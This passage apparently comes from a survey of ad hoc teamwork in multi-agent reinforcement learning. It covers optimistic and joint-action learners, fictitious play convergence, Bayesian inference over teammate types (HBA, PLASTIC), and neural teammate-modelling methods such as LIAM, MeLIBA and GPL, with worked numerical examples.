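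A penalty of −10 is fairly mild, though. At −100, if each agent considers its teammate's actions equally likely, the combined rule values the outer actions at −10 and the middle at about 1.33, so the agents would start by favouring the middle. They would favour the outer actions only if $\rho$ were above about 0.79. The weighted rule avoids the problem because it ignores the size of the penalty. Claus and Boutilier called these experiments preliminary, and the combined rule's success at −10 is little evidence of how it would do with large penalties.

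Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, took optimism further and dropped the counts. Their agents don't need to see each other's actions. Each assumes that its teammate will do its best part, and so records only the best reward that each action has ever brought. In a game without changing states, the update is

$$Q(a)\leftarrow\max\,(Q(a),\,r).$$

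In the climbing game, both agents end up valuing their first action at 11, and that value doesn't fall however many times they receive −30. The penalty game still has two equally good solutions, so Lauer and Riedmiller added a second rule, under which an agent changes its preferred action only when another action becomes strictly better. Suppose the agents first receive 10 when both play their first action. They receive that reward in the same round, so both switch to that action at once. If they later discover that playing their last action together also gives 10, both keep their first action as the preferred one.

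According to Matignon and colleagues, this method provably finds the best joint policy in any cooperative task with no randomness and a fully visible state. In their tests, it solved the climbing game in 100% of trials, compared with 16% for ordinary independent Q-learning.

Random rewards break it. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains why with a version of the climbing game in which matching on the middle pays either 14 or 0, with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner remembers the 14 and prefers it to a certain 11. Matignon and colleagues found that the optimistic learner succeeded in only 7% of trials in this game. In penalty games where the middle outcome paid 12 or 6 at random, it never succeeded, while ordinary Q-learning did so in 100% of trials with two agents and 98% with three. (With four or five agents,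 ordinary Q-learning mostly failed as well.)

An unreliable teammate causes the same problem for an optimistic learner as a random reward. Suppose that in the penalty game the teammate plays middle 95% of the time and first 5% of the time, whatever the ego agent does. The ego agent would average 1.9 by playing middle and 0.5 by playing first. But playing first will occasionally earn it 10, and an optimistic learner will choose first from then on. A joint action learner that counts the teammate's past actions would choose middle. Optimism seems reasonable when the teammate is running the same algorithm, but not when the teammate is unfamiliar.

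Later researchers tried to keep the benefits of optimism without having agents overvalue actions that had brought lucky rewards. Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents consider how often an action brought its best reward as well as how large that reward was. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, proposed agents that ignore most low rewards at first, while their teammates are still exploring, and ignore fewer as learning goes on. In a climbing game where every outcome was random, these lenient agents found the best joint action in about 94% of runs. The best Panait and colleagues could get from Kapetanakis and Kudenko's method was about 40%.

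Neural networks have not removed the underlying problem, which researchers call relative overgeneralisation. Agents learn to prefer an action that does tolerably well with many of a teammate's choices over one that does very well with only one of them. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), deep-learning methods without an optimistic update earned 150 or 175 over 25 rounds of the climbing game (6 or 7 a round), while agents with the update earned the maximum of 275. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game to test a new method.

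### What counting assumes

The frequencies of past actions are a sound model if the teammate draws its action from the same probabilities every round. The estimates then approach those probabilities over more rounds. If the teammate goes left with probability 0.5, the estimate of that probability is typically off by about 0.05 after 100 rounds.

If a teammate changes its policy, the counts mix old behaviour with new, and the more old data there is, the longer the estimate stays wrong. Counting can fail even when the teammate's policy is fixed, if its actions depend on what happened before. Suppose a teammate in the left-right game alternates between left and right. An agent that relies on counts will correctly estimate that the teammate goes left half the time, so it will go left every round and average 5. An agent that predicted the alternation would average 8.

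Two agents that both use fictitious play violate its assumption that the teammate is stationary, since each changes its behaviour in response to the other. Play can still converge, because the assumption can become true. Once both agents choose left, each becomes more confident that the other will choose left again and has even less reason to switch. From then on, both agents keep choosing left, so each has a stationary teammate.

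With a shared reward, the frequencies always converge to a Nash equilibrium eventually, whatever the starting point. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) cites Monderer and Shapley's proof of this, and proves that convergence can take an extremely long time. Panageas and colleagues built two-agent games in which the rewards rise one point at a time along a spiral through the table, with zeros everywhere else. The agents have to follow the whole spiral to reach the only equilibrium. At each step, the evidence for the next action has to outweigh all the evidence for the current one, as with A's slow move in the climbing game. The lower bound on the number of rounds grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions, and going from ten actions to twelve multiplies it by about 4,000.

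Even if the frequencies converge, the agents may never coordinate. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Sela and Herreiner, 1997) discusses an example by Fudenberg and Kreps in which two agents earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. The agents can keep switching actions at the same time and never match. Their frequencies approach one half for each action, which is technically an equilibrium, but they earn nothing.

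Sela and Herreiner proved that this almost never happens in games with two actions each, provided that agents choose at random when two actions look equally good. Suppose the agents in the left-right game never match. For both to keep switching, each must see the other go left about 37.5% of the time. But they always go opposite ways, so if one goes left 37.5% of the time, the other goes left 62.5% of the time. Both can't be at 37.5%, so they eventually match. The argument fails when both ways of matching give the same payoff, as in Fudenberg and Kreps's example, although even there random tie-breaking leads the agents to match if their payoffs and starting beliefs are rational numbers.

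Suppose an ego agent and a fictitious-play teammate have played right, the worse convention, for 100 rounds, and the ego agent tries to lead the teammate to left. It must play left alone for 61 rounds, losing 6 each time, before it starts to gain 4 a round. It comes out ahead only after at least 153 rounds, including those 61. The longer the history, the more rounds this takes, so an ego agent that plans a fixed number of rounds ahead will eventually find the switch not worth making.

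The shared reward matters for these convergence results. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) describes two groups of academics who want to agree on a doctrine but prefer different versions of it. If both groups use fictitious play, they can argue forever over one doctrine after another, with each argument lasting about five times as long as the one before. Foster and Young found that agents coordinate in the long run if they eventually forget old actions and occasionally act at random.

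Forgetting old actions is not always enough for agents to coordinate. Sela and Herreiner constructed games in which two agents with short memories never coordinate, mostly because each prefers a different outcome. When the agents share a reward, this construction prevents coordination only if they remember just one round, so that each copies the other's last move.

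## How can an agent infer which kind of teammate it has?

An agent that relies on counts has to learn about each new teammate from scratch. It can learn faster if it starts with a set of types, because a few actions may be enough to show which type fits. Each type is a complete policy, so the agent can also use it to predict what the teammate will do in new situations.

### Updating beliefs about types

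Before play starts, the ego agent gives each type $\theta$ a prior probability $P(\theta)$. After a history $H$, it revises these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta\mid H)\propto P(H\mid\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The likelihood $P(H\mid\theta)$ is the product of the probabilities that type $\theta$ gave to the actions the teammate actually took. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior probabilities. If $\pi_\theta(b\mid H)$ is the probability that type $\theta$ plays $b$ next, the ego agent maximises its expected reward in the next round by choosing

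$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid H)\sum_b \pi_\theta(b\mid H)\,R(a',b).$$

In the left-right game, suppose type A goes left with probability 0.9, type B goes left with probability 0.3, and the priors are equal. After the teammate goes left twice, the posterior for A is $0.81/(0.81+0.09)=0.9$.

The ego agent has to average over the types rather than reply only to the most likely one. If the posterior for B is 0.6, B is the more likely type, and the best reply to B alone is to go right. But averaged over the types, the teammate goes left with probability 0.54, so going left gives an average reward of 5.4 and going right only 2.76.

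### What an action reveals

In this example, the ego agent sees its teammate's action whichever action it takes itself. If each type goes left with its own fixed probability, the ego agent learns the same amount about its teammate's type from any of its actions. This is no longer true if a type responds to what the ego agent does.

Suppose the pair has settled on right, and the teammate either always goes right or copies the ego agent's last action. Both types go right for as long as the ego agent does, so the posterior never changes. The ego agent could find out which type it has by going left for two rounds. If the teammate always goes right, the pair loses 12 in reward. If it is a copier, the pair loses 6 once and gains 4 in every later round, as in the first section. With 20 rounds left, the test is worth running if the probability of a copier is above about 15%. An agent that maximises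 only its next reward would never run it.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, included this kind of reasoning in the value of an action. Let $b$ stand for everything the ego agent believes about the game and its teammate, together with the current state and as much of the history as it needs to predict the teammate. Then

$$Q(a,b)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r+\gamma V(b')\,],\qquad V(b)=\max_a Q(a,b),$$

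where $r$ is the next reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $b'$ is the updated $b$ after the ego agent has seen what happened. The value of $b'$ takes into account both what the ego agent has learned and how the teammate will respond to the new history. The agent therefore needs no separate exploration rule, such as the Boltzmann exploration of the previous section.

Solving these equations exactly is usually infeasible, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tried two approximations. The first computes the beliefs the agent could hold after the next round and treats them as fixed from then on. The second samples five possible versions of the game from the agent's beliefs and gives each action a bonus for what the agent might learn about that action's value. Learning an action's true value counts only if it would change the agent's choice, either because the action that looks best is actually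 worse than the second best or because another action is actually better than the one that looks best.

The first test used the penalty game with random rewards and an average penalty of −20. Two agents using the same method played each other in 30 runs. Claus and Boutilier's optimistic rules and Kapetanakis and Kudenko's method reached the average reward of 10 in almost every run. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Bayesian sampling method did so in 25 runs and the Bayesian one-step method in only 14. Yet both Bayesian methods earned more total discounted reward, because the optimistic agents had incurred so many penalties while learning.

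The difference was larger with a penalty of −100. Versions of the Bayesian methods that started with good information about the rewards settled on the safe reward of 2 in 22 and 23 of the 30 runs, but still earned much more than the optimistic methods. Settling for 2 can make sense because, at a discount factor of 0.95, earning 10 forever instead of 2 adds only 160 to the discounted total, and two penalties would more than cancel that gain.

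The Bayesian methods didn't always do best. WoLF-PHC, which adjusts its own action probabilities without modelling its teammate, earned more than the sampling method when the penalty was −20 and the discount factor was 0.75. In another game, two agents had to make the same choice in several states in a row to reach a reward of 10, but could instead take a reward of 2 at any point and start again. The sampling method found the best policy in 7 of 30 runs with a discount factor of 0.99, while WoLF-PHC rarely reached the last state.

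These experiments provide little evidence about influencing a teammate, though. The Bayesian agents modelled their teammates by counting past actions, as in fictitious play, so they could not represent a teammate that responds to them. The sampling method's bonus also covered only information about the game. The results are better evidence for taking into account the reward lost by exploring than for the value of learning about a teammate.

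### Planning against a set of types

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier left open how to represent realistic teammates without too much computation. In *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) had the designer supply a short list of types. In their algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), a type can be any program that takes in the history and returns action probabilities. HBA builds a tree of possible futures, weights each branch by the posterior probability of each type and the actions that type predicts, and picks the action with the highest expected return. The tree grows exponentially with the number of steps HBA looks ahead, so larger problems require sampling.

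The original HBA keeps its posterior fixed while it plans ahead. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes a later version that also updates the posterior within each hypothetical future. This version can therefore account for the benefit of a test such as going left twice, if its list includes the right types and it plans far enough ahead.

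Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in level-based foraging, in which agents collect food on a grid. Each agent and food item has a level, and agents can pick up an item only if the levels of the agents next to it add up to at least the item's level. In one test, three agents had to collect eight items. HBA's four types were simple rules, such as going to the closest food, and all assumed unlimited sight. The real teammates had limited sight, and some were learning algorithms, so none of the types was correct. Each teammate also had a 20% chance of being one that switched behaviour at random every 10 to 30 steps.

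HBA still earned over twice as much per step as three learning algorithms that started without types, among them Claus and Boutilier's joint action learner. It completed 83% of the tasks, while the others completed 73% to 75%. Types can evidently be very useful even when they are only roughly right. Six people who played the same games completed all of them, and earned more per step than even a version of HBA that knew the correct types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy think this is partly because people are better at planning.

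A variant of HBA did better still, earning over three times the other algorithms' reward per step. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies probabilities, so a type that gives zero probability to a single observed action is ruled out for good, even if the teammate later switches to it. The variant instead adds the probabilities and gives recent ones more weight. But adding can prevent the agent from ever becoming certain. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a teammate always takes the same action, and the agent considers two types, one that always takes that action and one that takes it half the time. A plain sum gives the correct type a probability of two thirds, however long they play.

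### Where the types come from

The designer can write the types by hand, as in HBA, or generate them automatically from the rules of the game. The types can also come from data on earlier teammates, as in PLASTIC, an algorithm that Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe in *Making Friends on the Fly* (2016). PLASTIC assumes that the ego agent knows how the environment works and that teammates may react to the agent but don't learn.

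One version, PLASTIC-Model, learns a separate model of each past teammate. In the pursuit game, where four predators must surround a randomly moving prey on a grid, it trained a decision tree on 50,000 steps of each kind of teammate's behavior to predict that teammate's next move. With a new team, it updates the probability of each model and plans by simulating many possible futures, sampling a model for each simulation according to these probabilities.

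Barrett and colleagues wanted to avoid discarding a good model after one wrong prediction. PLASTIC therefore multiplies a model's weight by $1-\eta(1-p)$ rather than by $p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the observed action and $\eta$ is at most 0.5. With $\eta=0.5$, two lefts in the earlier example raise the probability of type A to only 68%, instead of 90%.

They state that this rule is guaranteed to find the true model if the set contains it, but the guarantee fails for some teammates that act at random. Suppose a teammate goes left 70% of the time, and the set contains the correct model and one that always predicts left. After seven lefts and three rights, the correct model has 0.088 of its starting weight and the wrong model has 0.125, and the relative gap keeps growing on average.

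To test the planner on its own, Barrett and colleagues first gave the ego agent an exact model of its teammates' behavior. They compared this agent with one that behaved like its teammates. The table shows the average number of captures in 500 steps.

| Teammates | Grid | Behaving like the teammates | Planning with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight for the nearest free square next to the prey | 5 × 5 | 67.8 | 91.7 |
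| Leave the closest square to whoever is farthest away | 5 × 5 | 63.9 | 80.5 |
| Sometimes take a longer route | 20 × 20 | 6.1 | 15.1 |
| Pick a new target near the prey at every step | 20 × 20 | 2.6 | 14.5 |

So doing what the rest of the team does can be far from the best response. These figures don't show how well the agent infers types, because it already knew them.

The harder tests used teams that computer science students had written for two workshops without planning for them to work with outsiders. Barrett and colleagues measured how well each set of models predicted these teammates, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the 29 teams from the second workshop, the hand-written models scored 0.10 and the models learned from the students' teams scored 0.30. Leaving out the model of the team the agent was actually playing with lowered the score only to 0.28,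 so experience with other students' teams was nearly as useful for prediction as experience with the team itself. But the students had taken the same course and followed the same instructions, which may have made their teams unusually similar.

Planning by simulation is difficult in robot soccer because positions are continuous and actions have uncertain effects. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) therefore introduces PLASTIC-Policy, which learns and stores a policy for playing with each past team. When it joins a new team, it compares how play develops with similar moments in its records and follows the policy for the most likely match. Because it chooses a policy this way, it can make the mistake in the earlier example, where replying to the likelier type earned 2.76 instead of 5.4.

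It also needs a policy for every mix of teammates. With four kinds of teammate and three places to fill, that means 20 policies, whereas PLASTIC-Model needs only four models.

Barrett and colleagues used seven teams for the soccer tests, six from the 2013 RoboCup simulation league and one released as a starting point for new entrants. The ego agent joined the attack in games of two attackers against two defenders or four against five. They report that PLASTIC found similarities between new and old teams and adapted quickly in both pursuit and soccer. But many teams in the league build on the same released code, so some similarity was likely.

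*Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) notes that PLASTIC-Policy works only if the new team resembles one already in its library, and adds a way to keep learning when it doesn't. *CooT* (2025) reports that in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, PLASTIC scored 19.4 and a neural network that adapts directly to recent play scored 38.3. The test used only one kitchen layout, but it suggests that a fixed library can be a serious limitation.

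All these methods compare predictions with teammates' observed actions. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) proposes an algorithm for an ego agent that can't see its teammates' actions and observes only part of the environment.

### When none of the types is right

The teammate from the previous section alternates between left and right, but the ego agent still considers only type A, which goes left with probability 0.9, and type B, which goes left with probability 0.3. Each left-right pair has a probability of 0.09 under A and 0.21 under B, so each pair multiplies the odds in favour of B by 7/3. After five pairs, the ego agent assigns B a posterior probability of about 0.986, although the teammate is neither type.

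This lowers its reward. In the first six rounds, when it is still unsure, it goes left and earns 5 a round on average. From the ninth round on, it is confident enough in B to go right every time, and it averages 3. As in the previous section, counting would have earned 5 a round, and recognising the pattern would have earned 8. PLASTIC's gentler update would only delay the mistake, until about the 70th round with $\eta=0.5$.

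Bayes' rule is working correctly here, but its results depend on the assumption that the teammate's true type is in the set. If the ego agent had given an alternating type a prior of 1%, with the rest split equally between A and B, the posterior for the alternating type would be 98% after the same ten rounds. Albrecht and colleagues proved a general version of this, extending a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer. The ego agent's predictions of future play eventually become as accurate as one likes if the teammate has one fixed type, that type is in the set, and every type has a prior above zero.

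The ego agent may still never find out which type it is playing with. In one example, when the ego agent stops cooperating, one type starts to retaliate with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5, and neither cooperates again once it has started. From then on, both types predict the same behaviour, so further observations cannot tell them apart. These predictions are correct, and the ego agent needs nothing more for the rest of the interaction.

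Albrecht and colleagues also studied when wrong types do no harm, using tasks that give a reward only for finishing. They compared HBA with an ideal version that is always given the true types. If HBA picks only actions that the ideal version might also pick, the two finish with the same probability, as long as future rewards are not discounted and the types can't keep HBA in an endless loop. Even if the two pick different actions, they are equally likely to finish by any given time if their actions lead from one situation to the next with the same probabilities.

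Another alternating teammate illustrates the loop. It plays left, right, left, right, and the task ends when both agents choose the same action. Suppose the ego agent's set of types contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Both types are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict right in the second round, so the agents finish then. If the only type is "right, left, right, left", the ego agent expects to succeed in every round but always picks the wrong side, so it never finishes.

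A designer can check these conditions in advance only for teammates whose true types are known. An agent that meets a stranger can't tell from its posteriors whether the conditions hold, because posteriors only compare the types with each other. Albrecht and colleagues therefore propose a statistical test that the agent can run during play. The agent uses a type to generate artificial action sequences, scores them and the real sequence, and rejects the type if the real sequence's score would be too unusual for that type.

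The choice of score affects whether the test can rule out a wrong type. In the left-right example, type B would go left at least five times in ten rounds about 15% of the time, so a score based on the number of lefts would give no strong reason to reject it. But B would alternate perfectly for ten rounds less than 0.1% of the time, so a score based on the number of switches would give strong evidence against it. For this reason, the proposed test can combine several scores.

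An agent that rejects all its types needs another way to predict its teammate. One option is a model that learns during play. If the ego agent used a simple count of the teammate's past actions as a third model alongside A and B, the count would eventually predict better than B, and the agent would return to going left and earning 5. To earn 8, it would need a model that takes the teammate's previous action into account.

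### Why the prior can matter even after the truth is known

Albrecht and colleagues found that the prior could significantly affect HBA's long-term rewards, even though HBA often identified its teammate's type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20. They tested ten ways of setting the prior in 78 repeated games with two actions per player, and always included the true type among the ten types that HBA considered.

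The reason is that different priors led to different early actions, and the other player had already adapted to them. Looking further ahead sometimes helped HBA recover from a poor start, but sometimes made the prior matter more, because the types differed only in what they would do later. HBA consistently earned more with priors that favoured types it could do well with, a little like the optimistic learners in the previous section. These results are experimental, and the effect may be different when players share a reward, since the players disagreed about the best outcome in 57 of the 78 games.

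### Beliefs about beliefs

A teammate may also be trying to work out which type the ego agent is. Interactive POMDPs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proposed in 2005, represent this explicitly. The ego agent has beliefs about the state of the world and about its teammate's model. That model includes the teammate's beliefs about the world and the ego agent, and the nesting continues down to a chosen level, much as in Vidal and Durfee's hierarchy. The agents don't need to see the state or each other's actions directly.

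This makes the approach very general, but it requires a lot of computation. If every model at one level contains ten possible models at the next, three levels require 1,000 models at the bottom, and the agent has to update and plan with all of them. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy considered the available solution methods infeasible for most problems. HBA can avoid most of this computation because a type can contain a program that reasons about the ego agent, so HBA doesn't have to reconstruct that reasoning from nested beliefs.

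### Inferring abilities instead of policies

A type usually describes how a teammate behaves in one task, so it may be of little use to the ego agent in the next. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) instead infers what a partner is able to do, which can carry over between tasks. For example, a partner who can't lift a heavy box still can't lift it when the task changes.

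One method describes the partner with a list of yes-or-no abilities. After each task, it draws many lists from a prior and uses a planner to work out what the pair would have done if each list were true. It keeps the lists whose simulated behaviour is close enough to what happened. It then estimates the probability that the partner has an ability as the proportion of the kept lists that include it. The ego agent plans the next task for both agents, but carries out only its own part.

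Tisnikar and colleagues first tested this in a simulated household where a robot and a simulated human tidied up together. The 20 abilities allowed over a million combinations, but the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. The simulated human could correct the robot when their plans conflicted, and at first it corrected about 75% of the robot's actions. By the end, this had fallen below 30% with a human who could do nearly everything, and below 5% with one who could do much less.

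These simulated humans always followed the best plan for their abilities, which makes inference much easier. A real person may leave a box alone because it is too heavy, or because they would rather do something else. In Overcooked, where several plans can work about equally well, the estimates improved over five tasks but were less accurate than in the household. Tisnikar and colleagues also collected 225 recordings of 15 people playing the game, and found that the players often departed from the single plan the method predicted. Comparing their behaviour with a varied set of plans for each list of abilities substantially improved the estimates.

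## How do neural networks learn to represent a teammate?

An agent that chooses from a list of teammate types can recognise only the types on that list. A neural network can instead represent each teammate as a vector of numbers, called a latent representation. Similar teammates tend to get similar vectors, and a teammate that resembles two familiar types may get a vector between theirs. The network learns whatever numbers help it make predictions, so nobody decides in advance what each number means.

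### Encoder, decoder and policy

Most of these methods have three parts. An encoder turns the interaction history into a latent vector. A decoder predicts something about the teammate from this vector, and reducing the prediction error trains the encoder to include information useful for that prediction. The policy takes the vector as input along with the ego agent's latest observation.

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this design in their method LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling). Let $o_t$ and $a_t$ be the ego agent's observation and action at step $t$, and $o'_t$ and $a'_t$ the teammate's. The encoder $f$ computes the vector $z_t$ from the ego agent's own history, and the decoder $g$ tries to reconstruct what the teammate sees and does. Over an episode of $H$ steps, training minimises

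$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\lVert g^{o}(z_t)-o'_t\rVert^2-\log g^{a}(a'_t\mid z_t)\Big],\qquad z_t=f(o_{1:t},a_{1:t-1}).$$

The first term of the loss is the squared error in the reconstructed observation. The second term is smaller when the decoder gives a higher probability to the action the teammate took. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and 0.3 adds about 1.20.

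LIAM uses the teammate's observations and actions only as targets for the decoder, so it needs them only during training, when a designer can record them in simulation. After training, the ego agent drops the decoder and computes $z_t$ from its own past observations and actions.

The policy learns to maximize reward at the same time, but Papoudakis and colleagues don't let the reward signal change the encoder, so the prediction loss alone determines what $z_t$ contains.

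### Earlier steps

Parts of this design appeared in earlier work. DRON, from He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added to a Q-learning network a second network that encoded an opponent from hand-chosen features, such as how often it had made each kind of move. ToMnet, from Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, is an observer that predicts other agents but doesn't act, using one vector for an agent's lasting character and another for its current mental state. (A case study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) concludes that a later variant, ToMnet-N, still relies mainly on pattern recognition rather than on inferring mental states.)

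Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had the ego agent run its own policy in the other agent's place and adjust the assumed goal until the observed actions became likely, which works best when the two agents are alike. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made predicting the teammate's action a side task by adding a weighted prediction loss to the usual one:

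$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}.$$

In the simpler of the two versions, the policy never receives the prediction, and the side task affects it only by changing the layers they share. When two agents had to carry an object together, both versions eventually earned more reward than the same algorithm without the side task, and their learning was more stable.

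### LIAM: learning about a teammate from a limited view

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games, with ten fixed policies for the other agents in each. The one fully cooperative game shows why reconstructing the teammate's observations can help. Each of two agents must go to the landmark of its own colour but can see only the other agent's colour. They can send messages, but a message's meaning depends on which of the ten policies the teammate follows. The teammate observes the ego agent's colour, so an ego agent that reconstructs the teammate's observation finds out its own colour.

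After ten steps, LIAM identified both the teammate's action and the ego agent's colour more than 90% of the time. In one episode, the ego agent was red. By step 7, its reconstruction of its own colour favoured blue, and it was heading for the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and observing how the teammate reacted, and after step 10 it turned towards the red landmark.

In all three games, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent that could see the other agents' observations and actions during play than to a recurrent agent's returns without a modelling part. In the colour game, returns fell significantly when the decoder reconstructed only observations or only actions. They also fell when the encoder didn't receive the ego agent's own actions, which include its messages. Without these actions, the encoder can't connect the teammate's movements to the messages that caused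 them.

Papoudakis and colleagues also tried predicting only which of the ten policies the teammate was following, which is close to inferring a type. This did almost as well as LIAM in the colour game, where the policies use clearly different messages. In the other two games, the network couldn't tell the policies apart and received less reward.

These tests used the same ten policies as training, so they are good evidence that an agent can recognise familiar teammates from a limited view, but they don't show how it would do with new ones. LIAM also depends on the teammate's actions affecting what the ego agent observes. If they don't, the encoder can only learn an average over the teammates it trained with.

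### MeLIBA: representing uncertainty

LIAM's vector doesn't include a measure of how reliable it is. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MeLIBA, which represents this uncertainty with an encoder that produces a mean and a variance for each number in the latent representation. The policy receives both the means and the variances.

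MeLIBA also splits the representation into a lasting part $m$ and a changing part $m_t$, following ToMnet's distinction between character and mental state. For the teammate in the left-right game that copies the ego agent's last move, $m$ could record that it is a copier, and $m_t$ what the ego agent did last. If $q_t$ is the belief about both parts after $t$ steps, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log p(\text{teammate's future actions}\mid m,m_t)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\Vert\,q_{t-1})$$

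at each step. The first term is higher when the decoder predicts the rest of the teammate's actions in the episode well. The second measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step, so the encoder should change it only when the new evidence improves the predictions enough. The future actions are available only in training, from recorded episodes. During play, MeLIBA still needs to see the full state and the teammate's past actions, which LIAM doesn't.

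The policy trains on the total reward over whole episodes, with teammates drawn at random. An action that lowers the immediate reward but reveals the teammate's type can raise that total, so the policy can learn to explore. The learned policy approximates the Bayesian calculation that Chalkiadakis and Boutilier described, without solving their equations during play. For example, it could learn the previous section's two-round test for a copying teammate if copiers were common enough in training.

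The clearest demonstration used a competitive game, Chicken, in which a driver earns 8 by going straight while the other swerves, and both lose 1 if neither swerves. The three types of opponent swerved only after the ego agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row, respectively. MeLIBA learned the best strategy, which is to keep swerving until the opponent swerves, then use what this reveals about the opponent's type. The lasting part of the representation separated the three types within a step or two, and the changing part tracked the number of swerves. A version that had only the lasting part and used a decoder without memory couldn't solve the game.

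The cooperative test was a treasure hunt in which two agents took coloured coins to matching banks. Two of the three possible teammates each collected a single colour, and the third alternated. The ego agent did best by identifying its teammate and collecting the coins that teammate was not after. The returns below are averages over three training runs.

| Agent | Return |
|---|---|
| Three agents with teammate models, including MeLIBA | 10.0 to 10.2 |
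| Recurrent agent without a modelling part | 7.7 |
| Agent that cannot adapt to its teammate | 1.3 |

The two other agents with models did about as well as MeLIBA in the treasure hunt. One was MeLIBA without the changing part. The other was LIOM, an earlier method that gives the policy a random sample from the belief instead of its mean and variance. The treasure hunt is therefore evidence for learning to predict the teammate, but not for either of the features that distinguish MeLIBA. The evidence for those features comes from Chicken, where LIOM did badly.

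### GPL: teams whose membership changes

LIAM and MeLIBA assume a fixed number of agents. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) introduces GPL, a method for training an ego agent whose teammates may arrive and leave without notice. GPL uses graph neural networks, which treat each agent as a node and apply the same calculations to every node and every pair, so they can handle a team of any size.

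GPL computes a type vector for each agent from its behaviour so far, and a graph network uses these vectors to predict each teammate's next action. Other networks estimate how much each agent's action, and each pair of actions, adds to the ego agent's return. If $q_j(b)$ is the predicted probability that teammate $j$ plays $b$, the estimated value of the ego agent's action $a$ is

$$\bar Q(a)=Q_i(a)+\sum_{j}\sum_{b}\big[Q_j(b)+Q_{ij}(a,b)\big]q_j(b)+\sum_{j,k}\sum_{b,c}Q_{jk}(b,c)\,q_j(b)\,q_k(c),$$

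where $i$ is the ego agent and $j$ and $k$ are teammates. This is a neural version of Claus and Boutilier's joint action learner, which weighted the value of each joint action by how often the teammate had played its part.

Only $Q_i(a)$ and $Q_{ij}(a,b)$ depend on the ego agent's action, so only they affect which action looks best. The other terms help in training, because they credit teammates with rewards that the ego agent did little to produce. Splitting the value into terms for single agents and pairs also saves computation. With ten agents and five actions each, the nine teammates have almost two million joint actions, but the formula needs fewer than 2,000 terms for each action of the ego agent.

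GPL learns its predictions from teammates' observed actions, so it needs no information that is available only during training. It does need to observe the full state and every agent's actions, although *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) later extended it to partial observability.

In the main experiment, the ego agent trained in teams of up to three agents, then played in teams of up to five. It collected food in level-based foraging, hunted prey in Wolfpack, and defended a fort against attackers in FortAttack. The table compares the Q-learning version of GPL with simpler agents. The simpler agents that took predictions as an extra input used the same teammate model as GPL.

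| Agent | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| Graph network, predictions as extra input | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Graph network, no predictions | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Ordinary network, predictions as extra input | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| Ordinary network, no predictions | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |

GPL had the highest average in every game, though its lead in foraging was not statistically significant. Adding predictions as an input clearly raised the return in only one of the six comparisons, the graph network in Wolfpack. An agent that receives predictions this way has to learn how to combine them, and may learn a rule that suits only the team sizes it trained with. GPL instead combines them with a formula that applies to any team size.

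Rahman and colleagues think the values for pairs of actions explain GPL's advantage in FortAttack. GPL's estimate of how much a defender gains by shooting an attacker within range had a correlation of 0.85 with GPL's return. The same network computes this value for every defender, so an ego agent that has seen a teammate shoot an attacker can learn that it should shoot too. The simpler agents had to learn this from their own successful shots, which are rare early in training.

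### When the teammate is out of view

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIP, a method for agents that often can't see their partner, such as a robot in a kitchen. PIP's policy relies on a separate recurrent network that predicts where the partner is, where it will go, what it will do in the next few steps and what it tends to do over the longer term.

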